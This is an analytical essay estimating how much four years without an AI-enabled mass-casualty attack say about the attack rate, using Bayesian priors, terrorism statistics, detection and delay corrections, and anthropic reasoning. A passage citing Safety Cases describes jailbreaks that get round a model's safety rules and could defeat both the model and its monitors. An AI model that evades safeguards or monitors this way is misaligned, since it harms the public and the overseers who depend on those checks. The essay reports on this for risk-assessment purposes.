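The prior for the contrast agent was a beta distribution with a mean of 0.15 per cent, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75 per cent. This is equivalent to observing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 real patients, none of whom reacted, lowers the mean to 0.022 per cent and puts the 95 per cent upper limit at 0.11 per cent, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. Varying the weight of the prior from one to 5,000 imaginary patients, while keeping its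 mean the same, never raised the limit above 0.4 per cent.

The example also shows that an informative prior can easily imply more than its author intended. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 puts half of its probability on risks below one in 100 million. Nobody would claim to know that about a new drug, and the two stated assumptions don't seem to mean it. This concentration on tiny risks explains why the mean fell to a seventh after just 167 patients, even though the old agent would probably have harmed none of them either. Anyone who builds a prior from two plausible numbers should check what it implies about the rest of the range.

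Real data can also outweigh a poorly chosen prior. For the screening test that flagged Smith's daughter, the prior counted as much as 1,000 tests with one false alarm, and there had been 13,000 real tests. For AI-enabled attacks, the prior outweighs the data, because a prior with a mean of 1.5 per cent a year and a shape of 0.5 counts as much as 33 years of data, and there have been four real years.

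### An alternative to the rule of three

Not everyone who wants a single number wants to argue about priors. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call three standard methods for zero events "unduly pessimistic" and offer a replacement. Instead of fixing the chance of a clean record at 5 per cent, as the rule of three does, they choose it to make the largest expected error as small as possible. For zero events in n trials, the result is close to

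$$\frac{2}{5n}$$

If the risk were what the formula gives, a record with no attacks would have about a 67 per cent chance, so the formula is meant as a best guess. Its figure is less than a seventh of the rule of three's. For four years without an attack, the formula gives 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade. A gamma prior with a shape of 0.4 and no pseudo-years would give the same estimate, so the method's criterion for errors has much the same effect as an explicit prior. The estimate is still nearly seven times the experts' higher figure.

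*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a later paper by the same researchers and a doctor, applies the formula to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis. Nationally, about 1 per cent of cases ended in an avoidable death, while the hospital had none in its first 50 patients after the change. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6 per cent, so it can't show an improvement. The formula gives 0.8 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that the risk has fallen.

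The evidence is too weak to conclude that the hospital has improved, because a hospital that had changed nothing would have had a 61 per cent chance of the same clean record. The formula gives an estimate below 1 per cent after any run of more than 40 patients without an avoidable death, and an unchanged hospital has about a two in three chance of such a run. An estimate of 0.8 per cent may be reasonable as a best guess, but comparing best guesses ignores how uncertain they are.

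Quigley and Revie also criticise other statisticians for choosing a method only after seeing the data. Their simplified version does this to a small extent, because it uses 2/(5n) for zero events and the ordinary proportion x/n for one or more. But they derive both formulas from a single procedure and present them as approximations to it.

### Where a prior can come from

To set a prior for equipment that has never failed, engineers can use data from similar equipment or break the system down into parts for which failure data exist (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014, *Zero failure data*). Righetti's model of biological attacks uses the second method. Its 90 per cent range for the AI scenario is wide, with the top 85 times the bottom.

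The first route needs a reference class, a set of comparable cases. No terrorist attack of any kind killed more than 10,000 people in the 77 years from 1945 to late 2022. If we start from the Jeffreys prior and treat those years as b, the mean is 0.5/77, or 0.65 per cent a year, and adding the four years since lowers it to 0.62 per cent. If we start the count in 1968, when one major database of attacks begins, the figure for 2022 is about 0.9 per cent. Neither start date is obviously right. Both figures cover attacks without AI, so we would still have to judge how much AI adds. If we thought AI doubled the total rate, the rate of AI-enabled attacks would equal the old rate.

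A long period without an event can also be a poor guide to what follows. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, gives the example of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 relying only on history would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, because there had never been one. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

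Expert forecasts made before the results of Active Site's trial can also supply a rough prior. We can put a quarter of the probability on 0.005 per cent a year, half on the median forecast of 0.3 per cent and a quarter on 1 per cent. This prior has a mean of 0.401 per cent, and four years without an attack would lower it to 0.396 per cent.

Even this small change is too large, because the forecasters already knew that most of the period had passed without an attack. The forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent have the same problem, since experts gave them after roughly two of the four years had passed. Updating them on all four years counts the first two twice. Updating on only the last two lowers the mean of the 1.5 per cent prior to 1.42 per cent, rather than 1.34 per cent.

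### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

The sizes of the thousands of smaller terrorist attacks give some information about larger ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used them to ask how surprising the attack of 11 September 2001 was. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and removed the September 11 attack, which they counted as 2,749 deaths in New York. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

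They then looked only at the roughly 1,000 attacks that had killed at least ten. The sizes of these attacks fit a power law, a pattern in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people falls by the same factor each time x is multiplied by ten. Their estimate amounts to

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ deaths}) = \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{-1.4}$$

so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. For 2,749 deaths the formula gives 0.00039. Over 1,000 attacks we would expect 0.39 of that size, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.39), or about 32 per cent.

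The published figure is 30 per cent. To allow for luck in which attacks occurred, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from their data, fitted the curve to each and averaged the results. They also tried other curves that fitted the smaller attacks about equally well.

| Assumed tail | Chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
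| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–40% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

These chances correspond to between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent a year. Data up to 1998 gave a similar answer, so the result did not depend on hindsight. In 1998, this method would have given a substantial chance to an attack several times as deadly as the largest so far, which an analyst looking only at that largest attack would have had no reason to expect.

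For the running case we have to extrapolate further. The same power law gives 0.063 attacks with more than 10,000 deaths in 40 years, or 0.16 per cent a year, and 0.006 per cent a year for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths. These figures are much more sensitive to the shape of the curve. In 15 per cent of the random samples, the exponent was nearer 1.2 than 1.4. If the tail still starts at ten deaths, an exponent of 1.2 raises the rate about fourfold at the lower threshold, to 0.63 per cent a year, and about sixfold at the higher one.

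Other statisticians doubted that the curve continues that far. Mohler (2013), in another reply to the paper, asked whether attacks with knives or guns could ever kill 10,000 people. He also fitted a separate, steeper curve to the bombings that had killed more than about 80, which lowered the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as 9/11 from 37 to about 4 per cent. He chose the cutoff of 80 by eye and had only 43 bombings above it, so his estimate is fragile too. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. In two of their six tests, the 90 per cent ranges contained that answer only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

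The chance of an extremely deadly attack depends as much on the number of attacks as on the distribution of their death tolls. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 per cent chance of another attack as deadly as 9/11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000. No such attack occurred, which is weak evidence against the first two forecasts and stronger evidence against the third.

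Another weakness of the extrapolation as a prior for AI-enabled attacks is that it draws mostly on bombings and shootings, while the attacks forecasters fear most are biological. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. If AI makes them more common, a curve fitted to attacks before 2008 won't reflect the change. The 0.16 per cent is best treated as a rough base rate for terrorism without AI, and we would have to add a separate estimate of the uplift from AI.

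### What a wide prior loses

The yearly rates in these sources differ by a factor of more than 100, so a very wide prior could be reasonable. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave equal probability to five rates, each a tenth of the one before.

| Attacks a year | Probability in 2022 | Chance of four silent years | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 67% | 18.4% |
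| 0.01 | 20% | 96% | 26.4% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 99.6% | 27.3% |
| 0.0001 | 20% | 99.96% | 27.4% |

The mean rate falls from 0.22 to 0.026 attacks a year, a drop of almost 90 per cent. Nearly all of the drop comes from the top row, which lost most of its probability. That probability moved to the lower rows, but their odds relative to each other hardly changed. For example, the rates of one attack a century and one every 10,000 years were equally likely at first, and their odds are now 49 to 51.

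Someone with this prior should therefore be much less worried than in 2022, while someone who already thought rates above 1.5 per cent a year were very unlikely should be about as worried as before. Four more years without an attack would have a smaller effect, lowering the mean from 0.026 to 0.017, because the highest rate already has almost no probability.

If there had been one attack in the past four years, the probability that the rate is one a decade would have risen to 70 per cent, and the mean rate would be 0.26 attacks a year, slightly higher than in 2022.

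## Missed attacks, delays and changing rates

The bound of 0.75 attacks a year assumes that somebody would have recognised every AI-enabled attack, that attackers need no time to prepare, and that the danger was the same in 2022 as it is now. None of these assumptions is quite true, and most of the corrections have the same effect as shortening the period of observation. If the four years since ChatGPT's release provide only as much evidence as two years in which the assumptions held, the effective exposure is two years and the bound doubles to 1.5 attacks a year.

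### Attacks that nobody recognises

Suppose investigators recognise only a fraction q of AI-enabled attacks. Recognised attacks then occur at a rate of qλ instead of λ, so the chance of recording none in T years is e^(−qλT), and the bound becomes

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{qT}$$

If investigators recognise nine in ten attacks, the bound is 0.83 attacks a year. It rises to 1.5 if they recognise half and to 7.5 if they recognise one in ten.

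An attack that kills more than 10,000 people is hard to miss, but investigators could easily overlook AI's part in it. The attacker may be dead, may have deleted the conversations with the model, or may have run the model on a private computer, which leaves no company with records. Even complete records might not show whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI.

This problem is smaller than it looks in the running case. Investigators can overlook AI's part only in an attack they know about, and no terrorist attack with more than 10,000 deaths has come to light since 2022, with or without AI. The only attack that could be missing from the count is one that people mistook for something else, most plausibly a natural epidemic.

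A deliberate epidemic could pass for a natural one. Righetti mentions the influenza pandemic of 1977, which some researchers attribute to a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, and whose origin is still disputed almost half a century later. But terrorists usually want attention, and many talk beforehand. In one study he cites, 26 per cent of lone attackers revealed specific intentions, and in another, 76 per cent leaked something about their plans. A q of 0.5 would mean that half of all deliberate epidemics on this scale pass for natural ones, which is probably too pessimistic.

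At the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, q could be much lower. Attacks of that size often happen in wars where nobody examines the attackers' phones, and investigators may learn little about them, as the Nigerian raids show.

The most striking evidence of under-reporting concerns the poison ricin. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. That is more than 30 times the rate of public incidents, although not everyone who intends to use ricin carries out an attack. The specialists' figure is an opinion, but it isn't absurd, because American state and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop, and police may prefer to keep some cases quiet.

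If the same ratio applied to attacks with more than 10,000 deaths, q would be 1/30 and the bound would be 22.5 a year, allowing up to 90 such attacks in four years without anyone recognising one. We can infer almost nothing about attacks on this scale from the ricin figures, because police can keep a foiled plot quiet but cannot hide 10,000 deaths.

Hidden failures matter more for estimates of how many people try. They mean that more people are trying than we thought and that each is less likely to succeed. The 13 recorded pursuits of biological agents gave an upper bound of 21 per cent on the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the true number were 30 times as high, there would have been 390 failures and the bound would fall to about 0.8 per cent. But there would also be 30 times as many attempts each year, so the bound on the number of epidemics a year would hardly change.

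### Plots still in preparation

Someone who began planning an attack with a chatbot in the summer of 2026 may not be ready until 2027. If every attack takes L years to prepare, only plots that began in the first T − L years could have led to an attack by now. The bound is then

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{T-L}$$

A one-year delay leaves three years of effective exposure and raises the bound to 1.0 attacks a year. A two-year delay raises it to 1.5, and a three-year delay raises it to 3.0. With a delay of four years or more there is no bound, because no plot that began after ChatGPT's release would have had time to succeed.

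Smith and colleagues (2015), whom Righetti cites, found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, and 80 per cent of them after more than a year. For members of groups, the average was 370 days, and half were arrested after more than a year. Only 1,461 days have passed since ChatGPT's release, so if every lone attacker took exactly 1,900 days, we could infer nothing about them from the absence of cases so far.

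Real delays vary, and some plots are quick. To allow for this, we can take each day since the release and ask what share of the plots begun on that day would have surfaced by now. The sum of these shares is the effective exposure. A simple assumption is that a plot is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted. If the average delay is m years, the effective exposure is then

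$$T - m\left(1 - e^{-T/m}\right)$$

For lone attackers, m is 1,900 days, or 5.2 years, and the formula gives an effective exposure of 1.2 years and a bound of 2.5 attacks a year. The assumption fits lone attackers reasonably well, since it implies that 83 per cent of their plots last more than a year, close to the 80 per cent that Smith and colleagues found. For groups, the effective exposure is 3.0 years and the bound is 1.0 attacks a year.

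The figure for lone attackers is probably too high. It measures the time to arrest rather than to an attack, and Righetti notes that it's unclear how much illegal activity they engaged in before then. Some attackers will also have started preparing before chatbots existed. Someone who had been preparing since 2020 could have used ChatGPT for a final step in 2023, and the attack would have come to light soon afterward. AI may also shorten the preparation by making it easier.

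An epidemic takes time to kill people. Righetti counts deaths over up to three years, so an outbreak someone started in the autumn of 2026 might not have passed 10,000 deaths by December.

Delays matter less as the record gets longer. After ten years without an attack, a one-year delay would raise the bound only from 0.30 to 0.33.

### A rate that rises

The chatbots of late 2022 could do much less than those of 2026, so they may also have been much less dangerous. If the underlying rate of attacks has been rising, the early years had no attacks partly because there was little danger, and they are weak evidence about the present rate.

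Suppose the rate doubles every year and we want an upper bound on today's rate. Over the past year the rate averaged 72 per cent of what it is now, so that year counts as 0.72 years of exposure at today's rate. The year before counts as 0.36, and the two before that as 0.18 and 0.09. Together the four years count as 1.35 years, so the bound is 3/1.35, or 2.2 attacks a year.

For any steady growth rate g, the expected number of attacks over the whole period is today's rate multiplied by (1 − e^(−gT))/g. Setting this equal to 3 gives

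$$\lambda_{\text{today}} \le \frac{3g}{1-e^{-gT}}$$

Yearly doubling means that g is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. As T increases, the denominator approaches but never exceeds 1, so the bound cannot fall below 3g, which is about 2.1. Even a thousand years without an attack would not lower it past that limit, because with yearly doubling the distant past has almost no effect on the bound.

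| Growth of the rate | Bound on today's rate after 4 silent years | After 20 silent years | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Doubles every four years | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doubles every year | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Doubles every six months | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A rising rate changes how long we would have to wait. If the rate were steady, 200 years without an attack would rule out a rate of 1.5 per cent a year. If it doubles at least once every four years, no attack-free period can rule out a current rate of 1.5 per cent. The average rate over the past four years is still at most 0.75 attacks a year, because a rising rate changes only how we divide the three expected attacks among those years.

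We can't estimate the growth rate, g, from a count of zero, so it has to come from other evidence. One possibility is that the danger grows with the number of users. The bound of 1.8 attacks a year based on user-years assumes this, and comes from the same kind of correction. Another guide is Righetti's model, in which AI coaching raises the yearly risk of an epidemic sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. If the whole increase had happened steadily over the four years, the risk would have doubled every 17 months and the bound would be 1.7 attacks a year. But his scenario has no date, and his figures include epidemics that don't involve AI.

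The rate of attacks could also jump. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI system's good behaviour in pre-release tests may not last, because testers may put less effort into getting round its safety rules than the public does afterwards. The record since 2022 has a similar weakness if few capable people have yet tried to use AI for mass murder.

Exponential growth can't continue forever, if only because the number of people who want to kill on this scale is limited. But the attack rate could rise a lot before anyone had evidence of the increase. If a rate of 0.003 attacks a year doubled every year, it would pass 0.75 attacks a year within eight years, and there would be about a one in three chance that no attack had happened by then.

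### Choosing the starting date

We could start counting from when AI systems became good enough to matter, instead of assuming steady growth. For biological attacks, an obvious starting point is the launch of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks such as booking travel. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025), OpenAI announced on 17 July 2025 that it was classifying the system as a high biological risk, the first model it had classified this way. A model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, according to Fortune (2025).

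The period from that date to early December 2026 is about 16.5 months (1.375 years), so the bound is 3/1.375, or 2.2 attacks a year. This happens to match the result for yearly doubling. If each attack also takes a year to prepare, about 4.5 months of effective exposure remain, and the bound rises to 8.0 attacks a year.

July 2025 is an uncertain starting date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* calls the new classification precautionary and says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent summary of the company's tests, notes that the agent performed about as well on them as earlier models such as o3. The abilities of OpenAI's models may therefore not have changed much when the classification did. If we start instead in April 2025, when researchers had found that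 o3 matched the best of the virologists' teams, the bound is between 1.8 and 1.9.

A later start isn't necessarily better either. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI also decided to treat a model in its next main release as "High". Someone could argue for starting with that model, or with whichever one came out last month, but a one-month record gives a bound of 36 attacks a year. Anyone who restarts the record with each new model will always have a bound too high to be useful. It is safer to choose the start date for a stated reason, such as a test result, and keep to it.

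The same launch also began a change in the opposite direction. Before it, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that from then on the company's case rested on its safeguards. If those safeguards work, the rate today may be lower than before July 2025, which would make the earlier years more informative.

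Suppose the rate before July 2025 was r times what it is now. The 2.625 years before the launch then count r times over, and the bound on today's rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{today}} \le \frac{3}{2.625r + 1.375}$$

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a package of strong safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, which makes r about 3.1. The bound then falls to 0.31 attacks a year, less than half the uncorrected figure.

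That result holds only if the danger before July 2025 was as great as it would be now without safeguards. If the models' abilities tripled the risk while the safeguards cut it to a third, r is 1 and the bound is 0.75 again. The package the experts considered also included legal requirements for companies that sell synthetic genetic material, which OpenAI can't impose. So the calculation gives the size of the correction if safeguards work, but it doesn't establish whether they explain the absence of attacks.

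### Several corrections at once

Suppose investigators recognise half of all attacks and each attack takes a year to prepare. The effective exposure is the fraction recognised multiplied by the time left after the delay, which is 0.5 × (4 − 1), or 1.5 years. The bound is then 2.0 attacks a year.

Adding a rate that doubles every year makes a much larger difference. Here λ stands for the rate at which people begin plots that will succeed. The plots that have had time to surface began at least a year ago, when the rate was at most half of today's. The effective exposure is

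$$q \times \frac{e^{-gL} - e^{-gT}}{g} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.5 - 0.0625}{0.693} = 0.32 \text{ years}$$

The four years are then worth less than four months, and the bound is 9.5 attacks a year, almost 13 times the uncorrected figure.

The figure of 9.5 is too pessimistic to use as a cautious estimate, because each of its three assumptions leans pessimistic and combining them compounds the pessimism, as adding up separate regional bounds did. It shows how little the record alone could prove if all three assumptions were true.

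The corrections make little difference to the forecast of someone who already had a view of the rate. The gamma prior with a mean of 1.5 per cent a year counted as much as 33.3 years of observation. Four full years without an attack lowered its mean to 1.34 per cent. With an effective exposure of only 0.32 years, the mean is 0.5/33.65, or 1.49 per cent. The corrections therefore raise the forecast by about a tenth, compared with a thirteenfold rise in the bound.

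### Copycats and waves

The Poisson model also assumes that one attack doesn't make another more likely, an assumption that often fails for terrorism. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media reports of suicides and public shootings lead to imitation, and he thinks heavy coverage of a newly discovered virus might inspire several biological plots at once. The evidence is mixed, since the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

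Imitation makes a period without attacks more likely for a given average number of attacks, because the attacks come in clusters with longer gaps between them. If each original attack inspires two more on average, the average cluster contains three attacks. No attacks means no clusters, so the upper bound on clusters is 0.75 a year. The upper bound on attacks is three times as high, at 2.25 a year.

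Attacks can also cluster without imitation if they share a cause. Righetti describes terrorism as a "wave" phenomenon, in which motives and weapons change with world events. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s. Clymer and colleagues worry that failures in AI systems could also share a cause. A single jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules, could defeat both the model and the separate programs that monitor it. They argue that developers can see independent failures becoming more common before enough coincide to do great harm, but that failures with a shared cause may come without warning.

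Statisticians often describe bunched events with the negative binomial distribution. It has an average number of events, μ, and a shape, k, and the bunching is stronger when k is small. The chance of no events is

$$P(0) = \left(1 + \frac{\mu}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

When k is very large, this is almost the same as the Poisson formula, e^(−μ). When k is 1, it is 1/(1 + μ). Setting that to 5 per cent gives μ = 19, so seeing no attacks in four years is compatible with an average of up to 19 attacks over that period, rather than up to three attacks.

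| Shape k | Bound on the average number of attacks in four years | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No bunching (Poisson) | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 19 | 4.8 |

If imitation explains the bunching, the 19 attacks need not come from more independent causes. A negative binomial distribution with a shape of 1 and a mean of 19 is equivalent to an average of three clusters with a mean size of just over six attacks. The limit on the number of clusters is therefore unchanged, and only the number of attacks per cluster has grown.

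If shifting conditions explain it, the same formula describes an attack rate that varies between four-year periods according to a gamma distribution with shape k. With k = 1, about one period in ten has a rate less than a tenth of the average, and most periods with no attacks would be among these. An average of 19 attacks per period could then be relevant to the next four years, because conditions might return to normal.

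Using the 19 this way would be a mistake if the rate is unknown but constant. Suppose the true rate was drawn once, before 2022, from a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a mean of 4.75 attacks a year, and has stayed the same since. The four years without an attack are then strong evidence that the rate is low. Updating on them with Bayes' rule lowers the expected rate from 4.75 to 0.24 attacks a year, so not knowing the rate is no reason to expect many attacks after a long period without one.

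A shape of 1 is also rather extreme. As a rough comparison, if half of all four-year periods had five attacks a year, like the quieter years of jihadist violence, and half had 15, like the worse ones, the average would be ten and the standard deviation five. The shape of a gamma distribution is the square of the average divided by the variance, which here is 100/25, or 4, and the bound would be 1.1 attacks a year. Nobody can measure the shape for attacks with more than 10,000 deaths, since there have been none, but variation as strong as in this example would raise the bound by only about half.

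### Attacks that leave nobody to count them

An attack that killed everyone would leave no record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the same problem distorts estimates of natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. People can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived, so they will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no survivors. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody is left to observe.

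Their main example assumes a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in each period and a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 50 per cent chance of passing without an eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors therefore find eruptions in only one in 11 (5/55) past periods, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Their survival is also evidence, since it would have been very unlikely if eruptions were so common.

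To check his argument with numbers, suppose survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. If we take their survival for granted, this record is about four times as probable when the eruption rate is one in two per period as when it is one in 11. But life has a 39 per cent chance of lasting 11 periods at the lower rate and only a 0.14 per cent chance at the higher one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together, the record and the survival favour the lower rate by about 70 to one. The rate that best fits both is one in 11, the same as the rate in the survivors' record.

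Thomas compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog stays quiet, there were probably few heads. But someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, people who have counted all the eruptions learn nothing more about the eruption rate from having survived.

His opponents could reply that the dog would have been there whatever happened, whereas humans exist only if no eruption was fatal. Thomas answers with an observer on Mars who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's history. She has the same evidence about eruptions as the people on Earth, so he sees no reason why their estimates should differ from hers. This step is open to dispute, as Thomas expects, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence when the number of people depends on the event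 in question. He thinks that we should follow the known chances in ordinary cases, without first settling how to reason in the strange case of someone who doesn't know who they are.

Thomas gives a similar reply to research on human extinction by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They used our species' 200,000 years of survival to set an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, with the same formula that applies to the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks since 2022. They worried that the limit might be misleading, because a species may need that long to produce people who can study its history, and such people would always find that their species had survived a long time. Thomas points out that if humans needed 200,000 years to reach this stage, they did survive that long, which is good evidence that the extinction rate is low.

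For AI-enabled attacks, the outcome of this dispute makes almost no difference. Suppose Thomas is wrong and we have to correct for survival. If each attack leaves a share s of possible observers alive, the chance of silence among those who survive is e^(−sλT), and the bound is

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{sT}$$

This is the formula for missed attacks, with s in place of q. An attack that kills 10,000 of the world's eight billion people leaves 99.9999 per cent of them alive, so the bound rises only from 0.75 to 0.750001. An epidemic with ten million deaths, the top of the range in Righetti's model, would raise it to 0.751. Even if every attack killed a tenth of humanity, the bound would be only 0.83. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay that also rejects the correction, describes the same pattern. The supposed bias grows as the chance of human survival falls, and it becomes large only for attacks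 that would kill nearly everyone.

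## What the silence can and cannot support in arguments about AI

People could cite four years without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack as evidence that the warnings were wrong, that AI doesn't help attackers, that AI companies' safeguards work or that governments can relax their restrictions. We can test each conclusion by asking how likely four years without an attack would have been if it were false. If they would have been likely anyway, they are poor evidence for that conclusion.

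### Have the warnings failed?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues openly from absence, but about a different danger, an AI system far more intelligent than people. It says that after 60 years without the expected warning signs, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, we should make "a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

A period without attacks always favours lower estimates of the attack rate over higher ones, but how far we should update depends on the rate that was forecast. Anyone who forecast an attack every year was almost certainly wrong, while four years without one are what we would expect if the chance were 1 per cent a year.

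Many warnings give no expected rate of attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who fears that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He gives no date, and the warning applies only once such a way exists, so no period without attacks could prove him wrong. That also makes the warning less useful as a forecast. Amodei hasn't withdrawn it, and in June 2026, according to Axios, he and senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter about the risk of AI-derived bioweapons.

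A warning can also be alarming even if it implies that several years will probably pass without an attack. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that, above a certain level of capability, models that anyone can download and run would raise the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. The essay puts COVID-19's toll at around 30 million deaths, so even 0.1 per cent means 30,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, there would still be a 99.6 per cent chance of four years without such a pandemic.

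### A forecast from 2005

An older set of warnings did include numbers and dates. Richard Lugar, who then chaired the United States Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the respondents' estimates for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. The last column shows the chance of ten years without such an attack if the median estimate was right.

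| Attack | Within five years, median (mean) | Within ten years, median (mean) | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | 80% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | 80% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | 85% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | 60% |

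The survey didn't define "numerous" deaths, so the chemical question is hard to score and the forecasts can't be compared directly with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. The biological question is easier to score. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. So no major biological attack happened between 2005 and 2015, however few deaths we require.

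The absence of a biological attack in the ten-year forecast period hardly counts against the median expert, who had put the chance of one at 20 per cent. That is about 2.2 per cent a year, and it would take more than 130 years without an attack to rule out that rate. But the forecasts of four of the 79 experts who answered the question did fail, because they had put the chance of an attack in that period at 97 per cent or higher.

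Combining all four kinds of attack gives a stronger test. Lugar put the combined risk at up to 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten, while warning that the four risks were not independent. If we assume that no chemical attack qualified, his ten-year figure implies a 30 per cent chance of a decade without an attack. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 10 per cent would have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance. The outcome was therefore three times as likely on the sceptic's estimate, which is reasonable evidence for the sceptic but well short of a refutation of Lugar's estimate.

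About four years after the survey, a contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), who admitted to being "lousy at statistics", suggested that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. But the combined estimate of 50 per cent still left an even chance that all five years would pass without an attack.

The warnings that people remember may also differ from those the experts gave. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) includes examples of how others used the survey. One headline gave a 70 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although that figure covered all four kinds of attack. Another site misreported the 30 to 40 per cent chances as a 30 to 40 per cent increase in likelihood. Checking those claims against events would test forecasts that the experts hadn't made.

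Baxter and colleagues also quote a 2005 criticism by Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* that doesn't depend on the record. He argued that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The same could be true of people who work on AI risk. That possibility is a reason to treat their estimates with caution, but a quiet period this short can't show whether the bias is large.

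### Does AI help attackers?

To learn from attack records whether AI has made attacks more likely, we would have to compare the rate before chatbots with the rate since. For terrorist attacks with more than 10,000 deaths, both counts are zero. The 77 years before ChatGPT give an upper bound of 0.04 attacks a year, and the four years since give 0.75. The second bound is higher only because the period is shorter, so the ratio of the two bounds doesn't tell us how much the danger has changed.

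Suppose the old rate was one attack in 10,000 years and AI has multiplied it by 100, to one a century. The chance of four years without an attack would still be 96 per cent, compared with 99.96 per cent if AI had changed nothing. A hundredfold increase in the rate could therefore easily have produced no attacks so far.

Serious sceptics rely on experiments as well as the absence of attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published ones. In a study by the research organisation RAND, 45 people planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. Judges did not score the chatbot users' plans significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant improvement.

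Peppin and colleagues also argue that getting information is only an early step, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the weapon. They found no studies linking better information to success in those later stages, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. Four of the review's 13 authors worked for AI companies, which have an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments it relies on came from elsewhere.

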